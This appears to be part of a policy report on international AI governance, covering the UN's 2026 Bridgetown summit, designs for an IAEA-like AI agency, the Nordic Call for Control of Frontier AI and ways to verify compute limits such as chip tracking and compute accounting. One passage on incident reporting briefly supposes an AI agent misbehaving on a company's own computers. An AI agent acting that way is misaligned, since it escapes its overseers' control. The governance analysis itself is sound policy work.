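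France had organised a briefing, so the members had no resolution to vote on. A binding resolution on frontier AI has little chance while the American government holds this position, because it can veto one. A resolution limited to biological weapons might have a better chance, because the Council has already legislated on those weapons and the American objection is mainly to new structures for governing AI as a whole. Russia could still block it rather than let the Council dictate national controls.

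### Bridgetown and the proposed framework

Two months later, on 23 November 2026, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, separate from the AI summit series. Ministers from Norway and Finland planned to attend, the United States was to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

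The location suited the argument that AI safety also concerns countries that only buy the technology. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said beforehand that rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while the poorest have six between them. Mottley said a developer should have to pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. She also wanted governments to have a "kill switch" to cut off their access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale.

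At the end of the summit, Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He also told reporters, more cautiously, that the summit was asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework, which a government could do just by attending a meeting.

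Gill described the framework's planned contents in an interview with Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Countries would use common terms for AI risks, evaluate models in comparable ways, and share information about serious incidents and near misses. The framework would also include guidance on what a national testing body needs. Safeguards in different countries would work together, and outsiders could verify them independently. Each government would decide how to use the framework at home.

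Gill said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and would not impose one model on every country. These limits make it easier for governments to accept, and allow it to include both states that host frontier laboratories and states that only adapt open models. But they also make the promised oversight hard to arrange, because an independent overseer without legal powers would need companies' permission to examine their models, as METR did at OpenAI. Some advocates would give the job to a new international agency, which member states would first have to create.

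Gill hoped to make progress in 2027 at the second Global Dialogue in May, the Geneva AI Summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December, but the G20 summit falls after the deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities. The Secretary-General can't table a resolution in any case, so a group of member states would have to take up the proposal and get it through the kind of negotiation that removed the declaration in 2025.

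Supporters can point to some momentum. Norway and Finland had gathered 32 states and the European Commission behind a call for human control of frontier AI. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown meeting by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. The lists published at its launch named six states and ten companies. Macron wanted to make market access conditional on accepting the call's principles. However, the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the framework.

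The Bridgetown hosts also issued a call to action urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in developing countries' AI capacity. Participants suggested that countries in the same region share pools of the specialised chips that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN already supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

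The largest proposal is a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which revives the advisers' idea from 2024. Guterres asked for $3 billion in New Delhi in February 2026, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). Nine months later, the Bridgetown text called for initial pledges of about the same amount but named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. The sum is small compared with what the largest AI companies spend each year, so cost alone does not explain why nobody had offered to pay. Potential donors may want to know who will control the money and whether it will build testing skills or mainly increase the use of their competitors' products.

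The Bridgetown discussions excluded military AI, although Guterres repeated his demand for a ban on weapons that choose and kill people without human control. States negotiate on autonomous weapons separately in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They extended those talks shortly before the Bridgetown summit, but only until 2028, according to an Associated Press report cited by Berliner Zeitung.

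### Wide membership and weak powers

The UN's process was slow. Britain organised the Bletchley Park summit in about five months, while 22 months passed between the advisers' report and the first Global Dialogue. Most of that time went on creating the two bodies and choosing the Panel's members. Governments will not begin consultations on "common understandings" until the second Dialogue, nearly three years after the report. The delay comes mainly from the need to satisfy every delegation, so adding more meetings would not solve it.

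Small states had real influence over the process. Diplomats from Costa Rica, Spain, El Salvador and Estonia ran the negotiations and the Dialogue, and countries without an AI industry made capacity-building one of the Dialogue's main subjects. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) predicted before the Dialogue's launch that the new bodies would be "mostly powerless" but could set agendas. The first Dialogue fits that prediction, though the agenda it set was mostly about development.

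Wide membership is most useful for tasks such as warning about incidents or agreeing on common terms, which work better with more countries. It may also help small buyers bargain. Barbados can't make a large American company accept a kill-switch clause in its contract, because the company could do without the sale. The company would find it harder to refuse a hundred governments that insisted on the same clause. Those governments could agree on it at the Dialogue without involving the Security Council or needing the consent of the United States.

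The UN is a poor place to start seeking limits on what frontier laboratories may build, because the General Assembly can't impose them and the United States can veto them in the Security Council. When the Assembly reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, it may decide whether and how the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Governments can then seek a stronger mandate for the two bodies, or try to weaken or end them.

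## Designing an international agency for AI

António Guterres thinks people need international oversight to keep control of AI, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). No existing body has the legal power to provide it. Since 2023, company heads, politicians and researchers have suggested creating one, usually comparing it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA also writes safety standards, helps countries treat cancer and coordinates the response to nuclear accidents, so people who want an "IAEA for AI" may have different agencies in mind.

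### Six jobs and who does them now

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) identifies work that needs doing and describes four bodies that could do it: a commission that builds expert consensus, an organisation that sets safety standards and helps governments apply them, a partnership that widens access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. The UN Scientific Panel now does the commission's job. The table covers the other three jobs, along with inspection, licensing and emergency response.

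| Job | A body that does it in another field | Who does it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Industrial standards bodies publish voluntary standards; the network of AI safety institutes works on test methods |
| Inspecting | The IAEA; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | No international body |
| Licensing | The International Seabed Authority, for mineral exploration in the deep sea | No international body |
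| Responding to emergencies | The World Health Organization (WHO) | No international body; signatories of the Paris Call will study a mechanism |
| Sharing benefits | The IAEA, through training and equipment | UN training centres and voluntary summit platforms |
| Joint research | CERN, for particle physics | The institutes run joint tests but have no shared laboratory |

International licensing is rare. Even nuclear power stations are licensed by national regulators, not the IAEA. The Seabed Authority can grant contracts because the deep seabed belongs to no state, whereas every AI data centre is on some state's territory. An agency that could refuse a licence to train a model would have authority over what the United States or China allows its own companies to build.

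Emergency response requires much less of governments. The WHO's rules require a government to notify the organisation within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. A similar rule for AI could have required the United States to tell other governments about the Hugging Face break-in within a day of learning how serious it was. It would not have required anyone to hand over a model or admit inspectors. Governments can also agree on such a rule quickly. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion.

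Some of these jobs conflict. An agency that promotes a technology has a reason to play down its dangers, and a researcher may speak less freely to a colleague who could report a violation. The IAEA has combined promotion and inspection since it began, so one agency can do both. Promotion came first, and the founders used it to get countries to accept inspectors at all.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear technology was far more ambitious. In January 1946, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on atomic energy. A group of American officials and scientists led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal then worked out a plan. They concluded that inspectors could not reliably police uranium mines and enrichment plants that belonged to rival states, so they proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants itself.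 If a state seized a mine or plant, other states would know at once that it intended to build nuclear weapons.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised version in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed before controls began, and it would not give up its veto.

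Each plan would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and forgo nuclear weapons while the United States still had them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether others were building bombs in secret. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

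Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that radical schemes for control can win broad support when people think a technology threatens their existence, but that this support can be weak and cynical. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union could both say they favoured international control of nuclear weapons while proposing terms they expected the other to refuse. A government's statement of support for an AI agency deserves the same suspicion until that government says what it would give up first.

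### How the IAEA got its powers

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency to the General Assembly in December 1953, and the IAEA came into being in July 1957. It offered countries help with reactors, materials and training if they promised not to use that help for weapons and let inspectors check. It did not own mines or take control of any country's nuclear weapons.

At first, inspectors could look only at items that countries had acquired on these terms or had volunteered for inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required its members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. In 1997, 40 years after the IAEA was founded, its members responded by approving a model agreement that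 gives inspectors wider access, including to places a government has not declared. Each country can still choose whether to accept it.

The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers never accepted the same duties. They let the agency inspect some civilian sites, but not their weapons. The IAEA has mainly checked that other countries do not build nuclear weapons.

About 180 states belong to the IAEA and meet once a year. Between meetings, a 35-member Board of Governors makes most decisions. The outgoing board picks 13 members from the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 by region. The leading nuclear countries are therefore almost sure of a seat, but none has a veto. An AI agency could copy this arrangement to reassure the United States and China that it would not make decisions without them, though a vote they could lose might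 not satisfy either country.

The agency's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of it pays for inspections and related work. The Finnish foreign minister's estimate of Meta's 2026 spending on chips implies that the company spends the equivalent of the whole budget in less than two days. An AI inspectorate would probably need fewer inspectors but would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. The cost would still be small for the countries involved, so a lack of money is unlikely to stop them.

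If IAEA inspectors find that a state has broken its obligations, the agency's board can order the state to correct the violation and reports it to the UN Security Council. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw its help and suspend the state's membership. The board reported North Korea in 1993 and again in 2003, but the Council imposed broad sanctions over the nuclear programme only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. The Council acted faster on Iran, imposing sanctions ten months after the board reported it in February 2006. An AI agency that referred violations to the Council would face a harder problem, because the companies it most needed to check would be based in two countries that can veto the Council's decisions.

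### What people mean by an "IAEA for AI"

The best-known proposal is *Governance of superintelligence*, in which OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most powerful systems. Once a project passed a threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority could inspect it, require audits, test whether it met safety standards, and restrict its deployment. Weaker systems would be exempt, and each country would still decide questions such as what an AI model may say. The agency would have more power than the IAEA, which cannot stop a state from starting up a civilian reactor.

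Guterres said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but stressed that only member states could create one. The next month, he told the Security Council that the UN's aviation organisation and climate panel could also be models. This suggests he had in mind a UN body to provide expertise and set rules, and had not decided whether it should carry out inspections. The advisers he appointed considered an agency in their September 2024 report and decided not to recommend one yet. They thought it might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

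The break-ins and warnings of 2026 revived the idea. A candidate to succeed Guterres wanted rules for AI like those for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Altman told the G7 summit in Évian in June that countries needed an "international forum" to set guardrails and should not leave safety to technology companies, Newsday reported. A forum could be anything from a yearly meeting to an organisation with its own staff.

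Other researchers want an agency that would prevent some AI from being built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above a fixed amount of computation and track advanced chips. The plan is closer to the Baruch Plan than to the IAEA because it would also restrict the countries that are ahead in AI.

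### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Afina and Lewis (2023), of Chatham House, argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that AI is too different from nuclear technology to be governed the same way. Four differences matter most for an agency's design, and supporters of the comparison have a reply to each.

**Private developers.** Governments ran nearly all nuclear work when the IAEA began, while companies build today's frontier AI models and guard their methods from competitors. But IAEA inspectors already visit private nuclear plants, and the chemical weapons inspectorate visits private factories. In both cases, the state signs the treaty and passes laws requiring its companies to cooperate. Private development therefore doesn't rule out an AI agency, but the agency would need national laws behind it and strict rules on commercial secrets.

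An international agency would find AI models harder to track than uranium, which is heavy and scarce and leaves a detectable shortfall when it is stolen. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Supporters of an agency reply that inspectors could concentrate on chips and data centres, which can't be copied like software, and on what happens before a model's release. This argument is convincing as long as the most dangerous models need a lot of hardware, but it weakens as developers learn to do more with less hardware. It also gives an agency no control over models that are already public.

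**Wide civilian use.** The world has only a few hundred nuclear power reactors, but far too many people and businesses use AI for an agency to check them all. For this reason, OpenAI's leaders proposed exempting everything below a high threshold, which would leave only a handful of developers to check. The agency would then not cover most of the harm from AI in hiring, policing or advertising, and countries that care mainly about those harms would have less reason to join.

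The IAEA plans its inspections around the amount of nuclear material from which someone might make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, but AI has no agreed equivalent. The nuclear figure rests on physics and doesn't change with advances in other fields. Lawmakers have used compute thresholds for AI, which are rules that apply to any model trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, but these are a rough guide to danger. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, a developer could reach that ability after 27 months with a tenth of the original amount, and a threshold that used to catch the model would miss it.

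Defenders of the comparison can answer that an agency could revise its thresholds every year and add tests of what models can do. It would need the power to make these changes without a new treaty each time. States might hesitate to grant that power, because they would be agreeing to limits they had not yet seen.

The IAEA's bargain may be the hardest part to copy. In the 1950s, a country that wanted a reactor needed help from one of a few suppliers, so it had reason to accept inspectors in return. Most countries can now buy access to good AI models or download them free. However, the week before the Évian summit, the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, Newsday reported. If governments restrict frontier models more often, guaranteed access would become a valuable incentive, though not for the United States, which already has the models.

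The analogy with the IAEA is weak because the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that lead in AI. An exact copy of the nuclear system would inspect countries such as Finland and Kenya but not the United States or China.

The IAEA's history supports one argument for creating an AI agency even if it has few powers at first. The IAEA also began with few powers, trained its staff on easy cases and was in place when a crisis persuaded governments to give it more authority. An AI agency that spent its first years collecting incident reports might develop in the same way. But AI changes too quickly for the agency to take 40 years to become effective, as the IAEA did.

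### Certifying countries, as in civil aviation

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want an agency that would check governments and leave the companies to them. They propose an International AI Organization that would work in this way:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for how a country regulates civilian AI.
2. The organisation audits each country's laws and regulator and certifies those that meet the standards.
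3. Members pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains involve AI from a country without a certificate.
4. They can also refuse to sell such a country the chips and other inputs it needs.

Aviation already works in roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes the standards, and its auditors examine whether a country's aviation authority can supervise its airlines, but don't inspect the airlines themselves. Governments with large markets put pressure on countries that fall short. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator judged that Mexico no longer met ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023, when the regulator restored the country's rating after Mexico had amended its aviation law.

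Under this design, foreigners would study a regulator's procedures and not a company's models, which avoids the risk of close inspections exposing secrets. It also gives countries a commercial reason to join. But an audit of a regulator cannot find a training run that the regulator doesn't know about or has agreed to hide. The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can tell which airline is landing, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Members could start with a narrower ban on the sale of uncertified models.

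The United States enforces aviation standards on other countries without facing enforcement from anyone of similar weight. The same would be true of AI certificates unless the European Union and other large markets were willing to shut out American models. Emmanuel Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Paris Call would use the same leverage on a smaller scale. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI, which makes their plan easier to accept but could tempt a government to move a risky project into its defence ministry.

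### A joint laboratory, as at CERN

CERN began in 1954, when 12 European countries pooled money for particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. It has no regulatory role, and its founding convention forbids work for military purposes and requires it to make its results available.

People who want a "CERN for AI" have at least two kinds of laboratory in mind. Ho and colleagues suggest one for safety research, which would give good researchers the computing power and access to advanced models that universities lack. They warn that companies might refuse to share their models, and that the project could attract safety researchers away from the companies where they have most influence over what gets built. Publishing everything, as CERN does, would be unwise for research on how to get past a model's safeguards.

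The other laboratory would build frontier models itself. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose banning the development of the most advanced AI everywhere else. If the ban worked, it would end the race between companies. The proposal is close to the international ownership that Acheson and Lilienthal wanted for uranium plants. But it would concentrate a great deal of power in one institution, and other countries would still need inspectors to enforce the ban.

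Without a ban, a joint laboratory that tried to compete at the frontier would add another competitor to the race, at great expense. Meta's estimated spending on chips in 2026 is dozens of times CERN's yearly budget. A laboratory for safety research could be useful at a much lower cost and could begin with a few willing countries.

### Peer review, as with money laundering

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members and no treaty. It publishes recommendations, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to following them. Experts from other countries visit each country or territory, check its laws, judge whether those laws work in practice and publish the result. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", and the worst cases go on a "black list".

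The task force cannot fine anyone, but banks and investors read its lists. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that when a country was listed, the money flowing into it fell on average by 7.6% of GDP. Governments therefore work hard to get off the list.

A similar body for AI could start within months, since it would not need a treaty. But it is unclear who would play the banks' role. Insurers might charge more to cover companies that use models from a badly regulated country, or cloud providers might refuse to host those models, but neither routinely does so yet. Reviews would also need to be more frequent, since the task force plans to review each member only about once every six years. And a government can pass a good law to please its reviewers and then fail to enforce it.

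The G7 has discussed something similar. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters at Évian that the countries and companies there had become more supportive of a forum where democracies could work towards common standards. Lehane hoped the standards would help those countries keep access to frontier models, according to Semafor. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired for seven years. That board, which also has no treaty, coordinates regulators, warns of risks and reviews how its members carry out what they have agreed.

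The Financial Stability Board includes China, which a forum of democracies would not. When the board was founded, its members had just lived through a crisis that hurt nearly all of them, so they did not need to be convinced that one was possible.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland put the idea of an agency to governments in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had warned publicly about the speed of AI development, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began telephoning other leaders. Støre argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would step in if three heads of arms companies said they were losing control of their products. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched their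 appeal at UN headquarters in New York five days later, on 21 September.

The text fills about a page. According to President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders ask three groups to act:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
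- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries everywhere have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The proposal's wording is less specific than that comparison. An institution that enables verification might employ inspectors, or it might only approve test methods and leave the testing to national institutes. In either case, it would have no authority to license or forbid anything. The leaders also ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but only a law can make a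 test mandatory for an unwilling company.

The third function, convening states, is the most original. Governments meet to decide what to do when a model shows a certain ability, such as carrying out a major cyber attack by itself. This requires someone to define the threshold, test models against it and report the results to the institution. The later summits did not produce the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul. A company that finds such an ability in an unreleased model has no duty to report it to an international body. The leaders also do not say what governments could decide once they met.

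The Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. Governments would have to negotiate all of that. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that Guterres nevertheless welcomed the Call on launch day and repeated its wording on the new institution.

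Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission initially endorsed the text. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The countries were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The group is unusually varied for a text about frontier AI, and most signatories were heads of state or government.

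By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. By the Bridgetown summit in late November, 32 states and the Commission had joined.

The United States, which did not endorse the Nordic text, rejects international control of AI in principle. Britain did not endorse it either, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement himself when Britain chairs the G20. France launched its own Paris Call seven weeks later, and of the six states that signed it at the start, only France had not already endorsed the Nordic text. Rivalry over who leads may therefore explain some of the absences, and that is easier to overcome than a disagreement about substance.

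Critics also came from outside government. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and thought that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right that enforcement need not wait for an agency. But it would help most where the companies have staff and assets, and Barbados or Kenya could not rely on it. Governments can also enforce existing laws while seeking an international agreement. The European Commission, for example, enforces the EU's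 AI Act and endorsed the Call.

Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on 28 October with leaders from 31 countries. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from the interested states will look at how to make the use of AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Without the absent powers, these states could make progress on a system for reporting incidents, a common list of thresholds and a pool of evaluators for countries that have none. The 32 states could run all three under a simple political agreement, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, and open them to others later. But inspecting an American or Chinese laboratory would require the consent of its government.

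## Verifying that an agreement is kept

Inspectors who gained entry to an AI laboratory would still need to know what to look for. Most proposals for verification in AI (how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it) start from the methods of nuclear inspectors, who look for missing material.

### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The IAEA calls its system of accounting, monitoring and inspection "safeguards". In a country without nuclear weapons it works roughly like this:

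1. The state declares how much nuclear material it has, where it is and in what form, and reports every later change.
2. Inspectors compare each plant's records with the state's reports. They count and weigh items and measure their radiation.
3. They put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. A seal doesn't keep anyone out, but it shows whether someone has opened the container.
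4. They send samples to laboratories for analysis. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few particles can reveal work that the state never reported.
5. If the figures don't match, they ask the state to explain. Small differences are normal, since material sticks in pipes and every measurement has some error. The agency takes serious anomalies that it can't resolve to its Board of Governors.

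The IAEA judges missing material against a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its glossary defines this as the approximate amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figures allow for losses during processing. Some critics think they are about eight times too high, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That would put the plutonium figure at about 1 kg.

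Before the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct and had few ways to find out whether it was complete. The Additional Protocol, the model agreement that followed in 1997, requires a state to declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take samples. The IAEA has counted 136 states with a protocol in force. In a state without one, the agency normally concludes only that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use.

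### What an AI inspector could count

Because models and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, most researchers propose counting computing power, or "compute". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the number of operations can be measured and is a rough guide to what a model can do.

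Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted the IAEA's approach to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. An inspector would have to confirm four things:

- the developer really did the work it declared;
- that work complied with the rules;
- the data centres it declared did no other large-scale work;
- it has no hidden data centres.

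A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these the inspectors check least well. Close monitoring of known data centres is therefore of little use if the state can easily hide another one.

### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre, where they could count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could do both immediately if governments let them in.

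An owner could still smuggle chips out or resell them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as an established but invasive method. It also discusses a new method, which is to ask an owner at short notice to send back particular chips. An owner who had secretly sold them would be caught. Servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location by sending it messages and timing its replies, since a slow reply suggests that the chip is far away. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies.

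Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so inspectors with help from intelligence agencies should find more. Analysts can recognise a data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment. This works reliably for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 chips, but may fail for smaller ones.

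A state that wanted to cheat could avoid large sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could train one model together over a network. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail as violations come to require less compute.

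### Checking what the chips did

A chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.) *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on the technology blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic also mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

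Inspectors could test such a claim by "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a log of what every chip did. Inspectors rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. They then add up the chip-hours they can't account for and check whether those hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call the need for mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

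Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited figures on how they use their compute. They think companies could cheat the basic version too easily for it to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000.

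Other methods reveal less to inspectors:

- **Power use.** A meter shows that a data centre is busy, but a climate simulation can use as much electricity as AI training. Software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but no one has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.
- **Network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. This would give inspectors evidence to check declarations against, but it can't reveal chips that nobody declared.
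- **Slow connections.** Inspectors could limit the data that flows between small groups of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology.

The most direct method would be a meter inside each chip. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. He argues that they need only meet the standard of an IAEA seal, which reveals tampering but does not prevent it.

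Sharing technical data of this kind has a precedent in arms control. Under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

### Models, incidents and whistleblowers

Inspectors could also test the finished model. They would learn more about its dangers this way than by counting chips, provided the developer gave them the right model and not a weaker version. Developers would worry about theft. Confidential computing could help both sides, because the chip runs only a program that both have approved, so the tester can't copy the model and the developer can't see the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect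 that skilled attackers could break into current versions of the technique.

Incident reports reveal failures that inspectors would not find by counting chips, and they require no new technology. A developer can evade the duty to report by keeping quiet. This is risky when the incident has an outside victim, as Hugging Face was, but much safer when an agent misbehaves only on the company's own computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could count a failure to report as a sign of complicity.

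Evaluators based inside an AI company could make it harder for the company to stay silent about incidents. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. Under a voluntary arrangement, however, the company could ask them to leave.

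Whistleblowers can expose almost any violation, including a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the methods closest to ready. Both methods depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal or frightened those people are, so they would probably work better against a company than against a secret government project. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other side's permission, but other countries may find it hard to verify the agencies' reports.

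### Why compute thresholds wear out

Suppose an agreement requires inspection of any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, used at 40% of its capacity, does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A developer would therefore need about 32,000 chips to complete the run in that time. If they were all in one place, the site would probably be visible in satellite images.

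But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the amount needed falls about sixfold each year.

| | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |

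At this rate, it would take only eight months for the number of chips needed to fall below 10,000, the fewest that satellites can reliably detect. The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues based it partly on three families of Meta's Llama models, and their range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. After two years, a developer would still need 32,000 chips if there were no improvement, but only 13 if the number fell fiftyfold each year.

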